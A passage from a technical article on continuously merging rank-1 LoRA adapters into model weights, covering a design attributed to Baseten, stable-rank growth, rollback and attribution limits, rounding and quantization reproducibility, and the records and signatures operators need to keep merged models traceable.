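Rank-1 updates can add up to a rich change if they point in different directions. Baseten measures this with the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. After T merges it should be at least about

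T / (1 + ρ(T − 1)),

where ρ is the largest overlap between any two updates. Baseten describes the growth as roughly linear when ρ is small, but the formula promises this only at first. With ρ = 0.01, it gives about 50 after 100 merges and 99 after 10,000, and it never exceeds 100.

Rollback and attribution in this design depend on the list of recent updates, which covers only a limited period. At one merge every five seconds, a server makes 17,280 merges a day, and a list of the last 1,000 goes back 83 minutes. If someone notices a fault the next morning, the update that caused it is no longer on the list. Keeping every update is possible but would take about 104 gigabytes a day, at about 6 megabytes for each rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A full copy of the model takes 16 gigabytes.

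Subtracting recent updates from BF16 weights is also subject to the rounding errors described earlier. Many of these tiny updates would have been lost to rounding during the merge. For quantized models, Baseten suggests accumulating the changes in a separate high-precision store and periodically merging them into the weights. Each update also depends on earlier ones, so removing an old update can spoil those that followed.

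Baseten presents this as a design and reports no deployment. It also doubts the approach, because continuous merging doesn't solve forgetting and gives up the option of swapping adapters for different customers. Baseten thinks it would suit a narrow task that stays much the same, such as writing clinical notes.

There is little evidence on how merging errors build up in practice. Li and colleagues merged adapters in sequence over five rounds, and the errors from merge-aware LoRA didn't compound. Scale-QLoRA collapsed once in the same experiment, possibly because a small, noisy test led them to choose the wrong checkpoint, and they draw no conclusion from the collapse.

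### What to keep

For a merged model to stay reversible and attributable, its operator has to keep:

- the base from before the first merge, or an exact record of every value that the merges overwrote
- every adapter, with its settings, in the order of the merges
- the merge recipe, including the software version, the number format and the rounding rule
- the digest of the merged file after each merge, and a full copy from time to time
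- for each update, a reference to its training data, the model it was trained on, and its test results

The full copies limit how many merges an operator has to repeat to return to a given time. For example, the operator can return to 14:00 by loading the noon copy and repeating the next two hours of merges.

An operator who records only "merged and converted to NVFP4" may not be able to produce the same file again, because the result depends on the quantization recipe. Li and colleagues quantized the same merged Llama weights with tools from five codebases and got six versions, no two of which were identical. Most of the differences were harmless, but Hugging Face's default method lowered the Banking77 score by about one point.

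The merged file also needs its own hash and signature, because the signatures on the base and the adapter cover different bytes and stay valid whatever happens during the merge. A signed statement can link the merged file's hash to the merge recipe and the hashes of the base and adapters. Anyone who has those files and the recipe can then repeat the merge and check that it produces the same hash.
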